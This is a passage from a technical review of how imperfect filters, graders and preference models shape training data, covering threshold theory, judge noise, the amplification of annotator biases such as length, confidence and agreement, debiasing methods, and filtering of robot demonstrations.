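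The theorem rests on several assumptions. The filter decides on each example independently of the others, and φ and ψ are the same for both groups. The points have many dimensions, arranged so that any two points from the same group are about equally similar. The amount of data is unlimited. Under these conditions, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every point if

p < φ / (φ + ψ),

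and disagrees with it on every point if p is above that value.

In the symmetric case, Feng and colleagues show that the classifier learns the right labels exactly when fewer faulty than correct examples survive the filter, or pψ < (1 − p)φ. Rearranging this inequality gives the threshold formula above. Since the classifier has only one flat boundary, it can't fit each wrong label separately, so it follows the majority of the surviving examples.

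For p = 0.3, the filters from the start of this section compare as follows:

| Filter | Faulty share after | Highest p the theorem allows | Correct minus faulty survivors, per 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 40 |
| φ = 0.8, ψ = 0.3 | 14% | 73% | 47 |
| φ = 0.4, ψ = 0.8 | 46% | 33% | 4 |

The last filter makes the data considerably worse, but the theorem still gives a perfect classifier because 46% is less than half. So when fewer than half of the original examples are faulty, the theorem's condition is weaker than φ > ψ and holds even without a filter.

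When more than half of the examples are faulty, φ must exceed ψ by a wider margin for the classifier to learn correctly. Suppose p = 0.8. A filter with φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.3 lowers the error share from 80% to 60%, but the classifier still learns everything backwards because most of the remaining examples are faulty. To prevent that, φ must be more than four times ψ.

When a policy acts in many situations, correct examples must be in the majority in each one. Suppose operators make a mistake 10% of the time in easy situations and 60% of the time in hard ones, and both kinds are equally common. The overall error rate is 35%, well below the 57% limit at which a filter with φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.6 stops leaving a correct majority. In the hard situations, however, 36 faulty and 32 correct demonstrations survive out of every 100, so a policy that always takes the most common action would be wrong every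 time there.

### Why the jump becomes gradual with finite data

A bad filter that does no harm in the theorem can do considerable harm in practice, because real datasets are finite and chance can easily reverse a small majority. The harmful filter in the table leaves, on average, only 4 more correct than faulty demonstrations per 100. With 100 demonstrations of a situation, the faulty ones would outnumber the correct ones about 29% of the time (if a coin flip settles ties). With 1,000 this falls to about 4%, and with 10,000 it practically never happens.

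El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, work this out for a linear classifier when the number of dimensions grows along with the amount of data. Their central quantity is

λ = (1 − p)φ − pψ,

the share of the original data that is correct and survives, minus the share that is faulty and survives. What the classifier learns is a mixture of the true direction separating the groups, in proportion to λ, and random variation that shrinks with more data. If λ is large, the true direction dominates. Near λ = 0 the random part dominates, and accuracy is close to guessing.

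The critical error rate is still φ/(φ + ψ). El Firdoussi and colleagues plot accuracy for φ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.3, which gives a critical rate of 73%. Accuracy falls gradually through 50% at that rate. The fall becomes steeper as the amount of data grows relative to the number of dimensions, and it approaches Feng and colleagues' jump as that ratio goes to infinity.

The researchers also tested the idea on an 11-billion-parameter language model, trained on 5,000 human preference pairs and up to 35,000 synthetic pairs, each consisting of a safe and a less safe answer. They swapped the two answers in 10% or 50% of the synthetic pairs, then applied a simulated filter with fixed keep rates. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2, adding synthetic data steadily improved the model's safety. With both rates at 0.5, performance dropped, and any benefit appeared only with very large amounts of synthetic data. By the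 formula, when half the synthetic pairs are swapped, the first filter reduces that share to 18%, while the second leaves it at 50%. The results support the theory, but in a setting where the researchers had made the errors random and independent.

In El Firdoussi and colleagues' analysis, the classifier loses accuracy even if the filter removes every wrong label. This is because the generator learned from a limited sample, so the synthetic inputs differ somewhat from real ones.

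### Matrices and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested their theory on two tasks further from its assumptions. In one, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) learned from 200,000 solved examples to compute the five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 symmetric matrix. An answer counted as correct if its total error was at most 1% of the total size of the true eigenvalues.

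With greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step, the model was right for 20.2% of matrices. The researchers then used beam search, which develops several promising answers in parallel. With 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model ranked most probable was right for only 19.2%. The model often produced a correct answer without ranking it first, so a good filter could improve accuracy considerably.

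For the main test, the team went back to greedy answers and built filters that kept every correct answer and a chosen fraction ψ of the wrong ones. They then trained new models from scratch on 1 to 10 million of the surviving examples. Without filtering, even 10 million examples, 50 times the generator's own training set, produced a model worse than the generator. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. For filters in between, accuracy rose with φ/(φ + ψ), as the theory predicts.

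The agreement on the threshold is weaker than Feng and colleagues suggest. With 10 million examples, the new models overtook the generator when φ/(φ + ψ) was about 0.65, which means ψ was about 0.54. They call this close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 80%, since greedy decoding was right only 20.2% of the time. At these values, 68% of the examples that passed the filter were still wrong, yet the new model matched the generator.

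The likely explanation is that most of the wrong answers were nearly right. At a tolerance of 2%, greedy accuracy was 66.9%, so nearly half of all answers missed by between 1% and 2%. The formula counts such an answer as faulty, but the model still learns something close to the truth from it. The ratio φ/(φ + ψ) was therefore useful for ranking filters on this task, but not for predicting where they would start to help.

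Data from a weak generator can also harm a model that is already good. Fine-tuning on a million of the generator's examples lowered one model's accuracy at the 2% tolerance from 93% to between 76% and 87%, depending on how the team sampled the examples.

The other task was news summarisation. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a large collection of articles with professional summaries. They then used it to summarise the whole collection, kept the best 12.5%, 25% or 50% of these summaries according to different selectors, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama-2 on them. They measured quality by how many words a summary shared with the professional one.

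Selecting by that measure itself worked best. A model trained on the top 12.5% even beat one trained on the entire collection with its original summaries. More surprisingly, selecting the summaries most predictable to Llama-3, a newer model that the team had fine-tuned to write better summaries than the generator, produced a model about as good as one trained on a random selection. But when Llama-2 selected its own summaries in the same way, the resulting model was better than the original generator.

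A better generator isn't necessarily a better selector. In the theory, φ and ψ depend on how accurate the generator and selector are and on how their errors are related. The measured keep rates also favoured Llama-2 over Llama-3, but this doesn't show that Llama-2 could recognise its own mistakes. Feng and colleagues suggest that it tended to select examples that were easy to learn from, and they note that it was choosing among articles the generator had never trained on. Some of the gain may have come from the choice of articles. The selectors also used predictability rather than a preference model trained on comparisons, so the result may not apply to such a model.

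### When examples are more or less wrong

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that Feng and colleagues treat errors as random label flips. A real generator's errors come from what it has learned wrongly, and they vary in size. Yi and colleagues instead study a model that estimates numerical parameters from a limited amount of real data. The model generates new data from its estimate, and a verifier accepts each new point only if it lies close enough to what the verifier's own parameters predict. The model then re-estimates its parameters from the accepted points.

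Filtering pulls the estimate toward the verifier's parameters. That reduces the random error from having little real data, but adds a bias if the verifier's parameters are wrong. A simplified version with one parameter shows the trade-off. Let v be the average squared error of the original estimate, which has no bias, and let Δ be the verifier's error. If filtering moves the estimate halfway to the verifier's value and the generated data are plentiful, the new average squared error is

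v/4 + Δ²/4,

which is an improvement if Δ² < 3v. With v = 1, a verifier that is off by 1 halves the error, while a verifier that is off by 2 increases it to 1.25. Now suppose the engineer collects ten times as much real data, so that v falls to 0.1. The verifier that is off by 1 now makes the estimate worse, raising its error to about 0.28. A filter that rescues a poor model can therefore damage a better one.

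Yi and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations with 100 real and 800 synthetic points. One round of filtering helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when it was large, and the effect changed smoothly in between. The trade-off may also appear in Feng and colleagues' simulations, where about 10,000 examples selected by their weakest verifier gave a better classifier than larger amounts did, probably because the classifier learned the verifier's mistakes more precisely from more data.

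The most recent work, *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026), adds that the effect depends on whether training on the accepted data updates all of a model's parameters or only some of them. Training can't correct errors in the frozen parameters, and those errors influence which examples pass the filter. The same filter can therefore have different effects on full and partial fine-tuning. Like Yi and colleagues, Sheen and Zhou prove their results for linear regression, which is much simpler than a large neural network.

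### Random mistakes by the judges

A preference model has to get its keep rates from judges, who make mistakes too. Suppose an attentive judge would prefer demonstration a to demonstration b with probability P, but a share e of all verdicts is flipped at random, for instance because the judge pressed the wrong key. The recorded verdict favours a if the judge prefers a and there is no flip, or prefers b and there is one:

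P_observed = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P_observed − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2).

When e, the fraction of verdicts flipped, is below one half, the factor 1 − 2e is positive and the demonstration that was ahead stays ahead. For example, if a fifth of the verdicts are flipped, a demonstration with a lead of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale wins 64% of comparisons instead of 73%. At e = 1/2 the verdicts carry no information, and above that the demonstration that was behind wins more often.

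Flips increase the number of comparisons needed. They multiply the lead by 1 − 2e, and the random error in a measured proportion falls only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so making up for the smaller lead takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many comparisons. That is 1.6 times as many for 10% flips, 2.8 times for 20%, 6 times for 30%, and 25 times for 40%.

Flips also compress the scores. With e = 0.2, even a demonstration that every attentive judge would prefer wins only 80% of its recorded comparisons, so no pair can appear more than about 1.4 apart. True leads of 1, 2 and 3 appear as 0.57, 0.99 and 1.22. If each demonstration meets every other equally often, the ranking stays the same, because flips change every demonstration's expected number of wins in the same way. Given enough data, a filter that keeps the top fraction would then select the same demonstrations, but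 one that uses a fixed score cut-off would not.

This protection is much weaker when there are too few labels. Suppose the preference model ranks a pair using only the majority of 25 verdicts. If the true lead is 1, the majority picks the worse demonstration less than 1% of the time when no verdicts are flipped, and 7% to 8% of the time when a fifth are. In practice most pairs get only one or a few verdicts, so the network has to average out the mistakes across similar pairs. A large network trained on little data may memorise the flips instead.

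Reinforcement learning has a similar rule. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy that learns from a grader which sometimes passes wrong answers and fails correct ones. The outcome depends on the sign of φ − ψ, where φ and ψ are now the grader's pass rates for correct and wrong answers. If it is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, and grader errors mainly slow the decline. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. For a grader that gives the wrong verdict with probability e, φ − ψ is 1 − 2e, the same factor as above. Filtering a fixed dataset once leaves some errors behind, but reinforcement learning keeps generating and grading new answers, so even a small positive φ − ψ can have a large effect over time.

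Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by adding artificial errors to the grading of Python programs written by a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on new problems rose when φ exceeded ψ and fell when it didn't.

### Mistakes that depend on the content

The argument for random flips fails when the chance of a mistake depends on what the judge is looking at. Suppose judges are wrong about 10% of pairs, and these are exactly the pairs in which a long wrong answer meets a short correct one. The overall error rate is far below one half, but for those pairs it is 100%, and more verdicts won't correct it. (The next section covers what happens when judges and demonstrators share such an error.)

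Automatic tests make this kind of mistake, because a test that misses a bug misses it every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, contrasts this with Plesner and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tolerates up to 15% random errors with little loss when the errors are drawn afresh each time. To see what persistent errors do, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks in two ways. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task.

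The original tests accepted many programs that failed the larger set, and an audit found that nearly half of those programs were wrong. Yet on new problems, the version trained with the larger test set passed only 0.2 percentage points more often. The model already produced the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and they did not become more common during training. Two other small models gave similar results.

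Persistent errors therefore don't always do much harm. But Zhang's models were small and trained for only 400 steps, and the experiment used reinforcement learning instead of filtering. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Zhang also discusses, persistent false acceptances did considerably more harm and sometimes made training collapse. The damage depended on which wrong answers the verifier accepted, and the overall error rate did not predict it.

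## When does filtering strengthen the annotators' own bias?

Sometimes a filter accepts wrong demonstrations because the judges like what is wrong with them. Suppose operators record 1,000 demonstrations of a robot arm stacking cubes. Of these, 800 are correct and 150 contain random slips. In the other 50, the operator releases the cube slightly too high. That can damage the cube, but it looks quick, and the judges have a taste for quick work. A filter built on their comparisons might give these results:

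| | Before | Keep rate | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 80% | 640 | 80% | 89.2% |
| Random slip | 150 | 20% | 30 | 15% | 4.2% |
| Early release | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 5% | 6.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 717.5 | | |

The total error share falls from 20% to 10.8%, but early release rises from 5% to 6.6%. By the test in the previous section this is a good filter, since it keeps 80% of the correct demonstrations and only 39% of the faulty ones. But the 39% averages a keep rate of 20% for slips and 95% for early releases. A cloned policy that samples its actions would release the cube too high about a third more often than the operators did, which is close to the most that the 1/q bound allows. (A later section covers what happens when this repeats over several rounds.)

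The same judges would not notice the problem. If they counted only the slips before and after filtering, they would find that errors had dropped from 15% to 4%. But early releases, which these judges overlook, rise from a quarter of all faults to 61%.

### Which features become more common

A short formula covers this example and any other. Let f be a feature of a demonstration, either a yes-or-no feature recorded as 1 or 0, or a quantity such as length. As before, k is the probability that the filter keeps the demonstration and q is the keep fraction. The average of f in the filtered data is then E[f k] / q, and subtracting the original average gives

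change in the average of f = E[f k] / q − E[f] = Cov(f, k) / q.

Cov(f, k) = E[f k] − E[f] E[k] is the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. For early release, the covariance is 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.7175, or about 0.0116. Dividing by 0.7175 gives 0.016, which is the rise from 5% to 6.6%. Biologists use the same formula to describe natural selection, as part of the Price equation.

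Filtering therefore makes a feature more common exactly when the feature correlates positively with the keep probability k within the data. If the engineer weights demonstrations in proportion to their scores, the feature must correlate positively with the score. With a cut-off, k is 1 above it and 0 below it, and the feature's correlation with k usually has the same sign as its correlation with the score. The signs can differ when a few faulty demonstrations get very high scores, as in the previous section's table of cut-offs.

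The next table changes only how the judges feel about early release and leaves the other keep rates as they were.

| Judges' attitude to early release | Keep rate | Early releases after | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike it as much as a slip | 20% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Ignore it | 80% | 5.6% | 9.9% |
| Favour it | 95% | 6.6% | 10.8% |

Filtering reduces early release only if the judges dislike it enough that the filter keeps a smaller share of those demonstrations than of the others. The filter keeps 670 of the 950 other demonstrations, or 70.5%. If the judges ignore early release, the filter keeps 80% of the demonstrations that contain it, the same as for correct ones, and early release becomes slightly more common because the filter removes so many demonstrations with slips. If the judges mildly dislike early release and the filter keeps 75%, its share still rises to 5.3%.

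In this example, early release spreads even when the judges are indifferent to it, because it never occurs with a slip. A feature that nobody has noticed can spread the same way if it accompanies otherwise good work. Suppose experienced operators supply 30 of every 100 demonstrations and always tilt the gripper, while beginners supply the other 70 and hold it straight. The judges look only at how well the cubes are stacked, and they keep 90% of the experienced operators' demonstrations and 50% of the beginners'. That leaves 27 demonstrations with a tilted gripper and 35 with a straight one, so the tilted share rises from 30% to 44%.

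Tilting may be harmless with cubes but cause failures with taller objects. Telling the judges to disregard tilting would change nothing, because they already disregard it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee reported in May 2026 that best-of-n selection can amplify a bias that only correlates with quality.

The preference model can add to the problem. In most of its training comparisons between the two groups, the winner has a tilted gripper. Those comparisons don't show whether the judges rewarded the skill or the tilt, so the model may learn to reward the tilt itself. It would then give lower scores to a skilled operator who holds the gripper straight, although no judge would.

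### How strict filtering selects for quality and bias together

Many features come in degrees. Suppose each demonstration has a quality Q and some other feature B, such as length, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The two are independent. The preference model's score is

S = Q + 0.5B + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances of independent parts add up, so S has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22.

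If Q, B and the noise all follow bell curves, a demonstration that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected quality of z × Cov(Q, S) / 1.22, or 0.82z, and an expected bias of 0.41z. The top 10% of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the second row below.

| Fraction kept | Average score, in standard deviations | Gain in quality | Gain in bias |
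|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.43 | 0.72 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.18 | 1.09 |

A stricter filter increases both quality and annotator bias, always adding two units of quality for each unit of bias. If a unit of bias did twice as much harm as a unit of quality did good, filtering would gain nothing at any strictness.

Filtering can raise B even if the preference model does not reward it. Suppose the score is only quality (Q) plus the noise, and B has a correlation of 0.5 with Q. Keeping the top 10% then raises average B by 0.78 standard deviations, slightly more than in the table, where the score rewarded B directly. If the score rewards B as it did in the table but B has a correlation of −0.5 with Q, the two effects cancel and average B does not change.

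The constant ratio depends on the assumption that quality and bias follow bell curves, because their averages then rise in a straight line with the score, however high it is. Real features often behave differently. For example, an answer can keep getting longer after its quality can no longer improve, so the highest scores may come mostly from length.

Suppose instead that B is a rare feature that occurs in 1% of demonstrations and adds 5 to the score regardless of quality. Keeping the top 10% raises quality by 1.45, and about 10% of the kept demonstrations have the feature. If only the top 1% are kept, quality rises by just 0.41 and 91% of the kept demonstrations have the feature. The bell-curve calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to mild filtering, but the effect of strict filtering depends on the extreme scores, and a small dataset provides little information about those.

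### Length

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the biases are in five real preference models. One dates from 2023 and uses DeBERTa, an older language model. The other four are newer and score near the top of a standard benchmark.

To test for length bias, the researchers used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect answer of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct answer to 477 words on average without changing the result. Each preference model had to score each version of the correct answer above the incorrect one. A model without length bias would succeed equally often with both versions.

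| Preference model | Success when the correct answer is concise | Success when it is verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the answers had similar lengths. Its 83.7% comes from picking the longer answer, which happened to be correct. The newer models favor shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this correction can go so far that a model scores a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one.

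On RewardBench 2, a benchmark with many kinds of prompts, the scores of all five models rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.61, so the newer models don't favour short text in general. This can be consistent with the GSM8K result, because longer answers to varied questions often contain more information, while the GSM8K rewrites only add words. A careful human judge might also mark down padding, but not so much that a wrong answer scores higher than a correct one.

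How much a filter favors length depends on the correlation between score and length among the demonstrations that compete with each other, which in best-of-n are the answers to a single prompt. When Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of 512 everyday instructions, this correlation averaged 0.17 for DeBERTa and −0.06 for AllenAI's model. Under the bell-curve assumption, best-of-64 would select answers about 0.4 standard deviations longer than average with DeBERTa and about 0.1 shorter with AllenAI's model. These shifts are much smaller than the GSM8K results might suggest.

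### Confidence, agreement and familiar style

The same five models penalise expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and left the wrong answers as plain statements. This lowered the models' accuracy at ranking the correct answer first by an average of 23 percentage points. Some models penalised uncertainty even in wrong answers, where it would be appropriate. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version less than 1% of the time.

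Overconfidence is likely to be an error that the answer writers and the preference model share. If the people or models who write answers tend to overstate their confidence, a filter using the preference model's scores will remove many of the answers that don't.

To measure bias toward agreeing with the user, the team kept only questions on which a preference model ranked the correct answer first, then added a line to the user's message suggesting a wrong answer. The best model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, then ranked the suggested answer above the correct one in 24% of cases, and DeBERTa did so in 63%. AllenAI's model did so in 58% despite its high benchmark score, so a high score does not protect against this bias. The result matters for filtering when prompts contain opinions, as many everyday questions do.

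Preference models can also be biased for or against the styles of particular language models. To roughly gauge whether a text was in one language model's style, Fein and colleagues measured whether it was more predictable to that model than to a panel of nine others. All five preference models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and each gave lower scores to text typical of some other model. These correlations are weak, and a style may accompany real quality. But if several language models supply the demonstrations, even a weak correlation will change how much of the filtered data comes from each.

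### Demographic statements

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained preference models on Reddit comments, using upvotes in place of judges' verdicts. They then gave the models two copies of the same answer, one with a statement such as "I am a woman" added at the start.

A model based on Llama 2 and trained on a legal-advice forum preferred the copy with that statement to the unmarked copy in 98.8% of cases, and to a copy beginning "I am a man." in about 90%. Because the copies were otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in score could decide every comparison. So the researchers also put the statement in front of only the worse of two different answers. The model's accuracy fell 18 percentage points from its usual 79%, which shows that the effect was large enough to outweigh real differences between answers.

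The bias seems to come from the preference data. The language models had different preferences before training, but similar ones after training on the Reddit comments. Models trained on another dataset, in which machines wrote the answers, preferred copies with no personal statement. Kumar and colleagues do not establish which property of the Reddit comments caused the preference. No voter compared two such copies, so the voters may have liked something that often accompanies personal statements.

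As the researchers acknowledge, people seldom begin an answer this way, so the experiment is a diagnostic test and does not predict what a filter would do to ordinary data. Their models also take both answers as input together, whereas a filter normally scores one demonstration at a time.

### How little biased data it takes

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added a known bias to clean data. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better, then added pairs with identical content in which the answer labelled better was in bold type or formatted as a list. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%. An ordinary preference model trained on the mixture rated bold text higher 89% of the time and lists higher 92.5% of the time.

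A few hundred bold pairs were enough because only the formatting could explain their labels, and nothing in the clean data contradicted that explanation. Randomly flipped labels do far less damage because they mostly average out.

The effect was milder in another test by Li and colleagues, although they altered far more data. They inserted "Yes, you are right." into 80% of the training pairs, placing it in the preferred answer in 70% of those pairs and in the worse answer in the rest. Here the paired answers also differed in content. Accuracy was 86.4% on clean test pairs and 79.7% when the phrase appeared in the worse answer. How consistently a feature predicts the verdict may therefore matter more than how often it occurs.

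A preference model can also learn to favor longer answers from data in which the preferred answers are shorter on average. In the data that Li and colleagues used to study length, preferred examples averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, yet the resulting model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a separate benchmark. Part of that correlation may reflect real quality, but the result shows that balancing average lengths in the training data isn't enough to prevent length bias.

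### Correcting a known bias

One remedy is to repair the comparison data. When Li and colleagues deleted the pairs with false formatting labels, the preference for bold text fell to 49% and the preference for lists to 52.5%, both close to the ideal of 50%. But all four of the model's scores on a general benchmark dropped by 4 to 8 points, a surprisingly large loss from removing about 2% of the data. In practice, engineers also don't have a list of the biased pairs.

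Kumar and colleagues added examples instead. They made three copies of each training pair and put randomly chosen demographic statements before the answers, so that the statements no longer predicted the verdict. The preferences between groups nearly disappeared and accuracy hardly changed, but the retrained models preferred answers with no statement. Training with statements about race also reduced gender bias, and vice versa, but each bias fell more when the statements were about the same attribute.

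Other methods change the training procedure. Li and colleagues train a small second network to use the preference model's internal state to predict which of two answers has the unwanted feature. The better this network does, the more they penalise the preference model. This lowered the preference for bold text to 51% and for lists to 52%. It had much less effect on length, whose correlation with the score fell from 0.53 to 0.47.

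Fein and colleagues correct a finished preference model without retraining it. They average its internal states over verbose answers and over concise ones, and take the difference as a direction p of length 1. If h is the internal state for a new answer, they compute the score from

h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along the length direction. AllenAI's success with verbose correct answers on GSM8K rose from 56% to 75.5%, while its success with concise ones stayed at about 82%. DeBERTa's fell from 84% to 47%, as one would expect if length had been doing all the work. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 declined only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

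The correction improved selection only slightly. With 64 candidates per GSM8K problem, the corrected models picked a correct answer 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, and none of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points. Their scores had hardly depended on length within a problem before the correction. On everyday instructions, the correction improved selection for four models and worsened it for AllenAI's.

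The method fails to correct a bias toward agreeing with the user. On multiple-choice mathematics, removing the "agreement" direction from AllenAI's model made it side with a mistaken user 89% of the time, up from 76%. When the model had been wrong and the user was right, it accepted the user's answer 28% of the time, down from 96%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the models represent agreement along the same directions as useful information, so that removing agreement also removes some of that information.

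A length correction also has to match the selection rule. Huang and colleagues proposed estimating how scores rise with length across all prompts and subtracting that trend. In Fein and colleagues' test on everyday instructions, this cut the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within single prompts, however, it averaged 0.12, slightly more than the 0.10 without correction. On GSM8K, best-of-64 accuracy with AllenAI's model fell by 3.6 points. The method may suit a filter that ranks a whole dataset, but it is a poor choice for best-of-n.

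### When correcting one bias increases another

Successfully removing one bias from the preference model may not improve the filtered data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that biasing features tend to correlate with each other, so removing the reward for one shifts the selection pressure to the others.

The covariance rule shows how this would work in a filter. Suppose a preference model rewards length L and confidence C as well as quality:

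S = Q + 0.5L + 0.5C + noise.

Quality is independent of L and C, which have a correlation of −0.5 because long answers contain more hedging. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier bell-curve example. An engineer keeps the top 10%, finds that the answers have become longer, and removes the 0.5L term from the score.

| | Gain in quality | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
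| Original score | 1.43 | +0.36 | +0.36 |
| Score without the length term | 1.43 | −0.36 | +0.72 |

The original score rewards both length and confidence, and these rewards partly offset each other because confident answers are shorter. Removing the reward for length therefore doubles the increase in confidence and makes answers shorter. Someone who tested only the length term would conclude that the change had completely succeeded.

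Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against one of the Skywork preference models and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy.

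The cause of the lost accuracy is less clear. The researchers chose the size of the length penalty in advance and did not fit it to the preference model's actual length bias, so the penalty may have been too large. The rise in confidence was also small compared with the loss of accuracy. A filter may show a weaker effect because it cannot generate new answers.

The correlations that the argument depends on exist in model output. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors had behaved badly, according to other users. Responses that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for differences between models and posts, so a filter that favours short answers would also tend to favour siding with the author. But when the researchers asked for only a yes-or-no verdict, they found no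 reliable link with length. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer. In their proof, the test set, the score and the correction stay the same, and only the starting policy changes. Depending on that policy, the same correction can succeed outright, succeed but increase another bias, or make the policy worse. The covariance rule suggests why, since a correlation measured on one set of answers may not hold in another.

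Measuring several features of the trained policy's own answers, along with their quality, does distinguish these outcomes. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve showed that the trained policy gave better answers, but did not report how other features changed.

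This check is easier when the filter runs once over a fixed dataset, because the engineer can compare each feature's average before and after filtering, with and without the correction, before training anything. The comparison covers only recorded features. In the stacking example, it would show the rise in tilted grippers only if the engineer had logged the gripper's angle.

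## What have experiments with robot demonstrations shown?

Success is easy to judge in robot tasks such as placing a nut on a peg, so researchers can test a filter by training a policy on the demonstrations it kept and counting successes. The count reflects any change in the data that makes the task fail, even one that nobody thought to log. But trials on real robots are slow, and many published results rest on only 10 or 20 per task.

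### Learning to Discern (L2D)

The clearest early test of a filter trained on quality comparisons is L2D, the segment-scoring method that Kuhar and colleagues tried on the nut-and-peg task, known as Square. The network that summarises the segments for the critic learns from triplets, each with an anchor segment, one that should end up near the anchor, and one that should end up further away:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far) + margin), where d is distance.

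In some of these triplets, the anchor and its neighbour came from different demonstrations of the same quality, and the third segment came from another quality group. In others, the anchor and its neighbour were both final segments, from demonstrations of any quality. Every complete demonstration ends with the nut on the peg, so the network should not treat that moment as a sign of quality.

Some of the critic's training pairs must have been mislabeled, since a segment from a good demonstration always counted as better, even if it was clumsy. These errors should mostly average out over many pairs.

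A Gaussian mixture model sorts the scored segments using one bell curve for each quality group, and assigns each segment to the group whose curve best fits its score. Rating a demonstration by its share of "good" segments works well for faults that persist throughout, but not for brief, serious ones. If each demonstration had 20 segments, one with a single dropped nut would rate 95%, higher than a safe one with two hesitant segments, which would rate 90%.

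In the harder test, with new operators, each method picked 50 of the 150 hidden demonstrations, and a policy trained on only those 50:

| Selection method | Good | Okay | Bad | Policy's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18 | 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Triplets only | 23 | 20 | 7 | 36% |
| ELICIT (similarity to an expert policy) | 23 | 20 | 7 | 38% |
| Plain preference learning, adapted from T-REX | 27 | 20 | 3 | 38% |
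| L2D | 39 | 8 | 3 | 44% |
| Perfect selection | 50 | 0 | 0 | 46% |

If "okay" demonstrations count as faulty, L2D keeps good demonstrations at a rate of φ = 0.78 and faulty ones at ψ = 0.11, compared with 0.54 and 0.23 for plain preference learning. This large improvement in selection raised success by only 6 points. Most of the gain over random selection came with the first big cut in bad demonstrations, from 16 to 7. Replacing okay demonstrations with good ones added less.

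Kuhar and colleagues don't give the number of simulated trials, but every rate is a multiple of 2%, which is consistent with 50 trials per rate. If there were 50, the lead over random selection is unlikely to be luck, but the lead over plain preference learning could easily be.

With familiar operators, L2D found 43 of the 50 good demonstrations. The policy trained on these picks plus 50 labelled good demonstrations, and it succeeded 66% of the time, the same as with perfect selection and well above the 44% for random picks. (These rates are higher than those in the table partly because the policy had twice as much data.)

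### What the quality labels measured

Giving the critic each step's relative position in the demonstration (t/T for step t of T) separated its scores for good, okay and bad demonstrations more than any other single change. Kuhar and colleagues attribute this to the context it provides, but t/T also reveals a demonstration's length, because it increases by 1/T at every step. The critic may therefore have learned, in part, to score shorter demonstrations higher.

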